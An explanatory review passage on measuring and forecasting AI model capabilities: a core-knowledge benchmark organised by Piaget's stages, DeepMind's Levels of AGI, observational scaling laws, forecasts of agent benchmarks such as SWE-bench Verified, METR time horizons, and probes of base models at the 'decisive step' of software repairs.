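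Their benchmark has 1,503 questions about twelve abilities. In one type of video, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. Five of the abilities belong to Piaget's sensorimotor stage, four to the concrete operational stage and three to the formal operational stage. The researchers treated the preoperational stage as a transition with no distinct abilities. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for some abilities.

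| Ability | Stage | Humans | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Sensorimotor | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Seeing a scene from another viewpoint | Concrete operational | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Intuitive physics | Concrete operational | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Using tools | Formal operational | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Tool use here means understanding how to use physical objects to achieve a goal. It does not include calling a search engine or running code, so a score of 97% is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would do as an agent.

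The models generally did worse on the abilities that children acquire first. Li and colleagues also compared models trained to reason at length with similar models without this training, and found no significant difference on ten of the twelve abilities. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the scores do not describe current models.

The pattern also varies more between models than the averages suggest. Seven of the 30 models with detailed results score 55 to 83% on viewpoint questions but only 24 to 35% on understanding intentions, the reverse of GPT-4o's profile. This may be a real difference between models. But the researchers' table may contain an error, because most of the reasoning models in it do unusually well on viewpoint questions, while the researchers write that models trained to reason do worse on them.

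### Early abilities and model size

To find out whether larger models do better, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relation between size and score for each ability. The slope was significantly lower for seven of the nine sensorimotor and concrete operational abilities than for the formal operational ones. These seven were

- telling where one object ends and another begins,
- knowing that objects remain whole as they move,
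- knowing that hidden objects still exist,
- understanding space,
- intuitive physics,
- conservation, and
- taking another viewpoint.

Scores for taking another viewpoint even fell as models got larger. The two exceptions were understanding how categories contain one another and recognising that an object's properties stay the same when its appearance changes.

These slopes are evidence against waiting for larger models to acquire the missing abilities, at least if developers train them in the same way. But the slopes don't isolate the effect of size, because models from different developers also differ in their training data and how they process images.

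In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested whether correct answers came from understanding. They made a second version of each of 45 questions, keeping the wording but changing the picture so that the opposite answer was correct. For instance, a bridge of constant width seems to get narrower when seen from one end. A model that has learned to answer "the same width" for every picture of a bridge would be right about this one but wrong about a bridge that actually narrows.

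Many models, including GPT-4o and some of the other largest ones, answered the original questions correctly and the changed ones wrongly. Another group did the reverse. Unlike humans, almost no model was equally accurate on both. A high score on an early ability can therefore come from a shortcut that fails when the situation changes. This is a serious problem for prediction because an agent constantly meets situations that differ from its training examples.

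### Whether early abilities support later ones

Li and colleagues also correlated the models' scores on the twelve abilities. Knowledge of hidden objects, space and the continuity of objects correlated only weakly with most later-stage abilities. Conservation, intuitive physics and taking another viewpoint also correlated weakly with abilities from other stages. The researchers conclude that early abilities do not support later ones in models as they do in children.

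Independent abilities would produce weak correlations, but weak correlations can also have other causes. Of the 30 models with detailed results, 23 scored above 90% on tool use. When nearly all models do well on a test, its scores can't correlate strongly with much else, even if the ability it measures depends on other abilities.

The same study also found that the core abilities, except intuitive physics and perspective-taking, correlated strongly with nearly all of 26 public benchmarks. Li and colleagues read this as evidence that core knowledge is essential to higher-level reasoning. But their models differ enormously in size and quality, which alone could produce the correlations. The core scores may therefore help to rank models, but they don't show that teaching a model conservation would raise its benchmark scores.

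Luo and colleagues, all three of whom also co-wrote the benchmark study, offer a developmental explanation for the missing abilities. Children learn about objects and space before they can follow abstract ideas, whereas a language model receives simple and abstract material together from the start. The model may also have learned the simple principles but be unable to retrieve them, because they are implicit in a huge variety of examples and not tied to any particular one. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, which gives some support to this second idea.

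Luo and colleagues see no reason the transformer design itself would prevent a model from acquiring core knowledge. They propose using physics simulators to turn experiments on children into large amounts of training data. One candidate is the three-mountain task, in which a child looks at a miniature landscape and picks the photograph that shows what a doll on the other side would see. A simulator could vary the landscape, the doll's position and the question, and label every example automatically.

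Training models on the simulated tasks would test dependence much better than correlations between finished models do. Researchers could train one model on these tasks and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare them on harder tasks that resemble neither. If only the first model improved, the early abilities would have helped with the later ones. If it improved only on tasks involving mountains and dolls, it would just have learned the test. Luo and his co-authors outlined the training method but did not run the experiment.

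They also concede that there may be more than one route to human-level intelligence, in which case models wouldn't need to acquire abilities in the same order as children. Li and colleagues reply that humans and other animals share some core knowledge, so every intelligent agent may need it, in which case any route to general intelligence should eventually produce it. A model that reliably did demanding work in unfamiliar situations but still failed well-designed tests of core knowledge would be strong evidence against their reply.

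### The Levels of AGI

Developers and forecasters more often use levels that refer to adult work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposed one such scheme. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The levels above level 0, which means no AI, are as follows.

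| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least at the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system can reach one of these levels on a narrow task or across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was superhuman at its one task. The researchers classed ChatGPT as an emerging general system in September 2023.

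These levels are ordered by definition, because a system in the top tenth is also in the top half. Brainerd calls this kind of order a measurement sequence. The scheme doesn't predict whether a model will become expert at chemistry before it becomes competent at judging character. Morris and colleagues consider that order important for safety, and warn that strong knowledge of chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. But a model's level doesn't show which of the two it acquired first.

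The level of a general system also depends on what counts as "most tasks", which the researchers leave open. Suppose a model performs at expert level on 60% of a benchmark's tasks and at emerging level on the other 40%. It is an expert system if "most" means more than half, but only an emerging one if "most" means at least 90%. The researchers expect the eventual threshold to be very high but below 100%.

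### Where agents come in the order

Morris and colleagues make a more substantial prediction with a second scale, which describes how much people leave to the system. They expected full autonomy to become feasible only with exceptional or superhuman general systems. At the lowest levels, people work without AI or use it as a tool for small parts of a task. At higher levels it acts as a consultant, then a collaborator, then an expert that leads the work, and finally a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one.

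Developers have since released many products called agents, before systems could outperform 99% of skilled adults at most tasks. This does not refute the prediction, because a fully autonomous system must act as people intend without continuous supervision and know when to consult them. An agent that books a trip while its user approves each payment is closer to a collaborator. The researchers also expected uneven abilities, and noted that a general system might operate more autonomously on tasks that suit its strengths. Its overall level would then be a poor guide to its performance as an agent on any particular task.

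OpenAI has used a scale with five levels: chatbots, which can hold a conversation; reasoners, which can solve problems at a human level; agents, which can act on a user's behalf; innovators, which can help to invent things; and organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization. Unlike the performance levels of Morris and colleagues, these levels describe different kinds of ability, so a system could in principle reach them in another order.

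AlphaFold is a counterexample to the idea that each level is a prerequisite for the next, because it contributed to scientific discovery without being able to converse or act on a user's behalf. The scale could reasonably be limited to general systems, but even a general model can have weak forms of several abilities at once. It might call a search tool correctly before it can solve difficult problems, and suggest a useful experiment before it can carry one out. Which level it reaches first then depends on the pass mark chosen for each, as with the invented scores for French and addition. The scale may still accurately describe the order in which a company expects to release products.

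### One age for uneven abilities

People also compare models with schoolchildren, for example by saying one is at the level of a high-school student. A child's age or school year is a useful guide to what they can do because many abilities develop over the same years, even if not in strict stages. A fifteen-year-old who can solve equations can almost certainly count a few objects. Luo and colleagues mention evidence that GPT-4o solved advanced mathematical problems but made mistakes when counting fewer than ten things.

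GPT-4o's results on the core-knowledge benchmark are just as hard to express as an age. Children typically begin to understand intentions in this sense at six or seven at the earliest, according to Luo and colleagues, and GPT-4o did this as well as adults. Children can take another person's viewpoint from as early as three, but GPT-4o answered fewer than half of those questions correctly. The first result suggests an age above seven and the second an age below three, so an average would misdescribe both abilities.

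The unevenness matters most when one task requires many abilities. Suppose a job has ten steps, each requiring a different ability, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the job about 35% of the time. A model that always gets nine steps right but always fails the tenth has the same average success rate per step, yet it will never complete the job.

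## Forecasting agents from general benchmark scores

Hundreds of finished models have scores on the same public tests, and researchers have used these scores to predict how well models will work as agents. Such studies can show whether inexpensive tests predict how models will rank on agent tasks and what scores they will reach. Because the studies use only finished models, they can't show whether models acquire skills in a fixed order during training.

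### Observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law relates performance to training compute. It usually holds only within one family of models, because some families gain more than others from the same compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replace compute with the models' benchmark scores. They assume that a few general capabilities determine how well a model does on any task, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

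To find the capabilities, they tabulated the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on a set of standard benchmarks, then applied principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, and each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

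The last step converts the components into a score on the target task. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's components, its predicted score is

Y = (1 − h) + h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the constants β and α to models whose target scores they know. The constant h, usually close to 1, allows for a minimum score above zero.

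Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the sum inside σ can also be written in terms of those scores. The table below applies Ruan and colleagues' weights for AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, to an invented model.

| Benchmark | Content | Weight | Model's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 2.34 | 0.70 | 1.64 |
| ARC-C | Science questions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
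| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Winogrande | Ambiguous pronouns | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.42 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 2.63 | 0.50 | 1.32 |

The products add up to about 4.40. Adding the constant, −6.37, gives −1.97, and σ(−1.97) is 0.12. With h = 0.99, the predicted AgentBench score is 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model's HumanEval score were 0.80 instead of 0.50, the prediction would rise to 0.24.

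If its GSM8K score rose by the same amount, the prediction would fall to 0.12. Learning mathematics is unlikely to make a model a worse agent, but the benchmarks are so closely correlated that the fit can give one of them a negative weight to offset the others. On AgentBoard, another collection of agent tasks, GSM8K has a large positive weight and MMLU a slightly negative one. HumanEval has the largest weight for both collections, which is why Ruan and colleagues single out programming as important for agents. These weights help predict a score, but they don't show which skills an agent needs.

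### How much evidence the agent result has behind it

For the agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues used chat models instead of base models. They fitted the formula to all but the top tenth of the models, then used it to predict the scores of that top tenth. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, even though these models scored more than 10 percentage points higher than the others.

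This does forecast stronger models' results from those of weaker models, but the researchers list only 27 chat models for the two benchmarks together. All date from 2023, and more than half are versions of Meta's Llama models, so they are not independent of one another. When the researchers held out the top fifth of models on AgentBench instead, the formula somewhat underestimated the strongest ones.

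They also published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked some of them against 20 newer base models. The forecasts held up reasonably well, but the checks they describe cover tasks such as arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, not agent tasks. They also couldn't compare their agent forecasts with forecasts from training compute, because companies such as OpenAI don't disclose how much compute they use. It is therefore unclear how much benchmark scores improve on training compute alone for forecasting agent performance.

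### Forecasts for January 2026

Ruan and colleagues' formula requires a model's benchmark scores, so it can't be applied to a model that nobody has built. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead tried to forecast the best score any model would reach by a given date. They compared six methods. Two use an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first use date or compute to predict a general measure of ability, then convert that into a benchmark score.

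The two general measures are the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

The researchers tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks that don't involve agents. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each later group from all the earlier ones. The table below gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

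| General measure | Prediction from compute | Prediction from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method that worked best used the release date to predict the first principal component, and then used that component to predict the score. But Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo rating for their agent forecasts because almost every leading model has one. The errors in these forecasts may be larger than the table suggests, since some test periods lasted only two months and the forecasts extended almost a year ahead.

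They made forecasts for three agent benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to repair 500 real software faults. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills. RE-Bench tests machine learning research engineering, and a score of 1 represents the level of a human expert. For the first two benchmarks, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. For RE-Bench, they used scores from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

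| Benchmark | Forecast with a simple scaffold | Forecast with the best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – |

The gap between the two SWE-bench forecasts shows how much performance depends on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the researchers' scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Its Elo rating was the same with both, so no method based on the rating alone could have predicted the difference.

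Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach specific benchmark scores. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For expert level on RE-Bench, their best guess was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much help for deciding when to prepare.

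### What happened on SWE-bench Verified

By January 2026, the best agents had come close to the higher forecast of 87% without reaching it. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast and well within the errors of the backtest. The forecast was too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because it did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

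But faulty tests in the benchmark may have lowered the scores. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

An agent that solved every task correctly could be sure of scoring only 83.6%, because it might fail all the faulty tests. To reach the forecast score of 87%, it would have to pass at least 17 of them, for instance by happening to write its solutions in the form the tests require. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% doesn't account for the faulty tests, so its error grows as scores approach the real ceiling.

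The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training, which could have raised their scores. Because the two flaws affect scores in opposite directions, the six-point miss doesn't show whether agents' actual skill at repairing software was below or above the forecast.

The forecast of 54% is harder to check, because it applies to one scaffold and developers usually publish results from their own scaffolds. Any comparison on Cybench or RE-Bench has the same problem, and scores there also depend on how many attempts and how much time the agent gets.

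### One general factor or several

These forecasts rely on a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. Several studies have found one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also looks for a small number of factors behind benchmark scores.

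Other studies have found more than one factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) that together explained 82% of the variance. The exact number of factors is uncertain because the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which they attribute to the small number of models.

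The language-modelling factor matters most for forecasting from pretraining. It covers next-token prediction and BLiMP, the grammar test that Shah and colleagues and Elgaar and Amiri used. It correlated only weakly with the reasoning factor (0.22), and the uncertainty range includes zero. Instruction-tuned models tended to score lower on language modelling (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). Post-training can therefore weaken the link between measurements made during pretraining and what the finished model can do.

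Following instructions also seems partly separate from other skills. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that, on a public leaderboard, scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, correlated negatively with scores on GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge, and MuSR, which tests reasoning. An agent needs both kinds of skill because it has to solve a problem and keep to the format its tools require.

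A general factor may also measure little more than model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks. The correlation fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could explain, so size explains only some of the agreement. Because Kearns did not control for the amount of training text, which also affects ability, the remaining correlation may still partly reflect compute.

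Kearns then built a model that treats size as a cause of the capabilities and allows for errors specific to each task. To test it, he left out one task at a time and predicted the highest-scoring fifth of models from the rest. The mean squared error, measured on a transformed scale rather than in percentage points, averaged 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Both did much better than size alone, so benchmark scores contain information that size doesn't, at least about other reasoning tasks.

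### A second dimension for agents

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Ruan and colleagues, it uses logistic curves to convert this score into an expected result on each benchmark. Epoch AI reports that the benchmarks' median correlation with the index is 0.90 and the lowest is 0.46. Some correlation is inevitable because every benchmark contributes to the index. Long time spans also inflate the correlations. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark can correlate strongly with the index even if it ranks current models differently.

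In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explains only about half the variance in benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues found nearly 80%, but their benchmarks were all short tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Epoch AI's set includes agent tasks, video and advanced mathematics. This wider range and the missing scores, which Epoch AI had to estimate, may each explain part of the difference.

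The second component, which is the one that matters for agents, gives positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer (OSWorld), doing office work in a simulated company (The Agent Company) and building factories in a video game. Its largest negative weights are for understanding video, visual reasoning and very difficult mathematics. A model that scores high on this component is therefore a better agent, and worse at vision or mathematics, than its general ability would suggest. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest.

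Two models with the same general score can therefore differ as agents, depending on what their developers worked on. The evidence for this second component is weak, because the component is only slightly larger than expected from random data, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on agents that write software.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs all the tasks, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. The correlations would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world a forecast would fail as soon as developers changed their priorities. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

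One possible test is whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual task that developers have not trained for. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. The benchmarks used to derive the factor also include little social reasoning, which academic scores predict less well.

### Predicting agent scores from 100 questions

A developer can also look for the test questions that best predict agent performance, without assuming a general factor. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) did this in *PACE* with 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They started with about 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks that don't involve agents. For each of four agent benchmarks, they chose 100 of these questions, partly by how closely the models' results on a question matched their ranking as agents. They then used a regression to predict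 agent scores from the results on those questions.

Even if none of the 60,000 questions had anything to do with agent performance, about 60 could show a correlation stronger than 0.8 with the scores of 13 models by chance. This estimate assumes that results on each question vary continuously, but many are just right or wrong. To guard against chance matches, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions using the other 13, and predicted the omitted model's score.

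| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research on the web) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

These are good results for tests that cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. The average rank correlation of 0.81 also comes from much newer models than the ones Ruan and colleagues studied. But 14 models make 91 pairs, so at 79% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified the tests put about 20 pairs in the wrong order, and a developer choosing between two similar models may well be comparing one of those pairs.

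Predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error but the lowest rank correlation, which can happen when the models' scores are close together. If they are, predicting the average of the other 13 models would also give a small error. Song and colleagues compare their method with running a random sample of the agent tasks, which costs about 100 times as much for the same accuracy. That comparison shows that the method saves money, but not how much more accurate it is than predicting the average.

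The questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores are also surprising, because 65 of the 100 involve images and 34 involve finding information, while the benchmark contains only text and code. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all the models can already do the basic planning and programming, so questions that test these skills no longer distinguish between models. This is a reasonable way to choose questions for a ranking, but it can leave out skills that are essential to the agent. A new model that was good at visual puzzles but poor at programming could get a high predicted score and fail as an agent.

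The researchers acknowledge that errors may grow for models with a different design or training method, and recommend updating the set of models regularly. They also ran all 14 models in the same scaffold, so their results don't show how well the method would work with a different one. The method applies only to models that can already work as agents, and base models need a different kind of probe.

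### Ordering tasks by human working time

METR measures progress without using other benchmarks. It times skilled people on each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and then gives the tasks to models. The human times put all the tasks in one order, from those that take seconds to those that take many hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

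To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80%, (t/H)^b must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is H × 4^(−1/b).

Suppose H, the 50% horizon, is 60 minutes. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes and the 99% horizon is only about 36 seconds. If b is 2, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have 80% horizons that differ by a factor of two. A user who can check the result and try again may care about the 50% horizon, but an agent that works without supervision needs a much higher success rate.

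METR (2026) gives the following 50% horizons in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |

A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

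Forecasters extend this trend by assuming the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, but the rate depends on the period they choose. In METR's January table, the doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A 320-minute horizon would grow to about 91 hours after a year at the faster rate and about 19 hours at the slower rate.

METR's tasks are also too easy for the newest models, which makes the trend hardest to measure for the models whose successors people most want to forecast. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time to estimate its 50% horizon. If a model passes nearly all the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures, and one badly designed task can change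 it substantially.

Even an accurate horizon averages over different kinds of tasks. With a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and b = 1, a model should fail about 8% of tasks that take a person five minutes. The curve doesn't show whether these failures are random or all involve the same skill, such as reading a diagram.

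## Measuring the capacity for tool use before post-training

Forecasts from general benchmark scores mostly concern finished models, which can already follow instructions. Developers have to make some expensive decisions earlier, such as which base model to post-train, when a model can only continue text. Base models usually score zero when run directly on an agent benchmark. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Five solved nothing, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained version solves 80.6% of the tasks. The sixth, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, solved 20.2%, although its post-trained version ranks only fourth among the six post-trained models.

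The main obstacle is the tool format. An agent acts by writing a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. A missing bracket can make the call unusable, and a base model may not write a call at all. When Yu and colleagues showed one model the log of a software repair task, ending with a header for the next tool call, it continued in prose 48% of the time. More than half of those continuations made up a reply from the tool or a message from the user, which is a sensible way to continue a log but doesn't advance the repair.

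A score of zero could therefore mean either that a model is bad at programming or that it is bad at the format. Researchers have tried to separate the two by turning agents' work into exam questions, letting a base model take over when a task is about to be solved, and adapting the scaffold to models that only continue text.

### What post-training needs from a base model

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers a theory of what these tests should measure. Coverage is the probability that a model gives to good responses, even if it usually produces bad ones. According to the theory, post-training and best-of-N sampling can succeed only if the base model has enough coverage. In best-of-N sampling, a developer generates N answers and keeps the best, which fails if none of them is good.

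Average loss can be a poor guide to coverage. In an invented example, model A has a 10% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. Model B is nearly certain to answer one correctly but has a 1% chance on the other. Both models have the same average loss per answer, about 2.3. But if a developer samples 20 answers to each question, model A has an 88% chance of getting each question right at least once. Model B is nearly certain to get one question right but has only an 18% chance on the other, so its average coverage is 59%. Post-training that rewards correct answers would therefore be more likely to have a correct answer to reward on both questions with model A.

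### Agents' work as exam questions

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) avoids tool calls by using questions that a base model can answer by continuing text. It has 3,727 questions about software engineering and 2,255 about web research. Qin, Xi and colleagues made them mainly from successful trajectories, which are records of an agent's thoughts, actions and results on a task, and also used some human-written instructions.

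One group of questions uses the setup instructions of 489 software projects published with research papers. A language model extracted the correct plan and made faulty copies by swapping, removing or adding steps, and the base model must pick out the correct one. In other questions, the base model reads the beginning of a trajectory and either chooses the next plan or writes the next command, which must match the original exactly. Most prompts include three solved examples.

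In the Qwen3 family, the model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 24% on the software questions, the 4 billion model averaged 39%, and the 8 and 30 billion models both averaged 42%. Qin and colleagues conclude that agent ability emerges at a critical size, but four models from one family are too few to show that size alone sets a threshold. Two models from other families with about 3 billion parameters scored only 23% and 24%, and the researchers attribute such differences to training data.

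The questions also don't fully remove the format problem. GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, scored 0% at writing the next command in a software repair, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The larger model can probably produce some correct commands, so formatting that breaks the exact match is a more plausible explanation for its score than a missing skill.

APTBench scores nevertheless rank models well. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test on ten base models, scores on the software questions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the post-trained versions' SWE-bench Verified scores, and scores on the web research questions had a rank correlation of 0.90. General tests are much worse at ranking models. Qin and colleagues found six models that scored between 86 and 88% on the MMLU exam questions but differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training.

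Surprisingly, questions about web research predict software repair as well as questions about software do. The best single predictor was how well a model's short answers in Chinese matched the reference answers, with a correlation of 0.99. Writing the next command in a software repair is much more similar to the target task, but its correlation was only 0.23. The overall score may therefore measure a base model's general quality more than any particular agent skill.

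Flaws in the answer keys are another reason to doubt what the questions measure. Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of the software questions and judged 727 (43%) invalid, because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally right. In one question, two options were the same sentence, "I need to run the script again", but only one counted as correct. They judged 133 of 147 questions about handling setup errors invalid.

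The exact percentages are uncertain because the audit used an automated review and the researchers who ran it were proposing a rival test. But even a much lower rate of flawed questions would make it hard to tell whether a model can handle errors. Scores on the error-handling questions still had a rank correlation of 0.77 with later performance, so a test can rank models without measuring the skill it is named after. Perhaps stronger models are better at guessing which option the writer of a flawed question had in mind.

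### The decisive step

Yu and colleagues wanted questions whose answers a computer could check by running software tests. They recorded successful trajectories, reconstructed the code after steps that changed it, and looked for the first point at which the tests passed. They define this decisive step as

T* = min{T ∈ C : V(P(T)) = 1},

where C is the set of steps that change the code, P(T) is the combined change up to and including step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The table below shows an invented trajectory in which an agent repairs a calendar program that treats every year as having 365 days.

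| Step | Action | Changes code? | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the calendar code | No | – |
| 2 | Open the relevant file | No | – |
| 3 | Write a script that reproduces the fault | Yes | Fail |
| 4 | Make every fourth year a leap year | Yes | Fail |
| 5 | Find that the year 1900 is still wrong | No | – |
| 6 | Exclude century years not divisible by 400 | Yes | Pass |
| 7 | Add a comment | Yes | Pass |

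Here C is {3, 4, 6, 7} and T* is 6. The researchers call the edit in step 6 the golden action because it solves the task when it follows steps 1 to 5. Agreement with the earlier steps would mainly show that a model imitates this agent. The comment in step 7 is unrelated to the fault.

To save time, the researchers used a binary search to find decisive steps. This search assumes that once the tests pass, they keep passing. If an agent repaired a fault, broke the code and then repaired it again, the search could select the wrong repair.

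### Three probes at the decisive step

The cheapest probe, Decisive-Action BPB, gives the base model steps 1 to 5 and measures the probability it assigns to the golden action. BPB stands for bits per byte:

BPB = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tⱼ | everything before tⱼ),

where the tⱼ are the tokens of the action and B is its length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into different tokens, and a lower value is better. The calculation leaves out the brackets and labels of the tool format.

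Small differences in BPB imply large differences in probability. On one set of trajectories, two models from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 0.100 and 0.149. At those rates, the chance of writing one particular 200-byte edit is about one in a million for the better model and one in 900 million for the other. Neither would reproduce the edit in practice. These figures understate the chance of solving the task, though, because a different edit might also work.

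In Patch MCQ, the base model chooses among the golden action and three edits at the same point that fail the tests. In the calendar example, one wrong option might exclude all century years, which would make 2000 an ordinary year. Each question appears with its options in four different orders, so any preference for the first option cancels out.

In prefix-conditioned pass@K, the most compute-intensive probe, the base model takes over at the decisive step. It makes K separate attempts, each with up to three steps to finish the repair, and succeeds if at least one passes the tests. The scaffold adds an instruction to edit the code and writes the first characters of the tool call for the model. In a small trial, supplying those characters raised the share of usable calls from 27% to 50%.

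The table below gives rank correlations between ten base models' scores and the results of their post-trained versions. The trajectories for the probes came from DeepSWE, which is neither of the target benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well models work on a command line.

| Test of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | −0.394 | −0.571 |
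| MBPP (short programs) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a large project) | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.930 |

When the probes used trajectories from SWE-bench Verified itself, Patch MCQ reached 0.903 and prefix-conditioned pass@16 reached 0.988. These figures are weaker evidence of prediction than those in the table, because the probes and the target share a benchmark. With 32 attempts instead of 16, the second figure fell to 0.906, as the strongest models' scores bunched together near the top.

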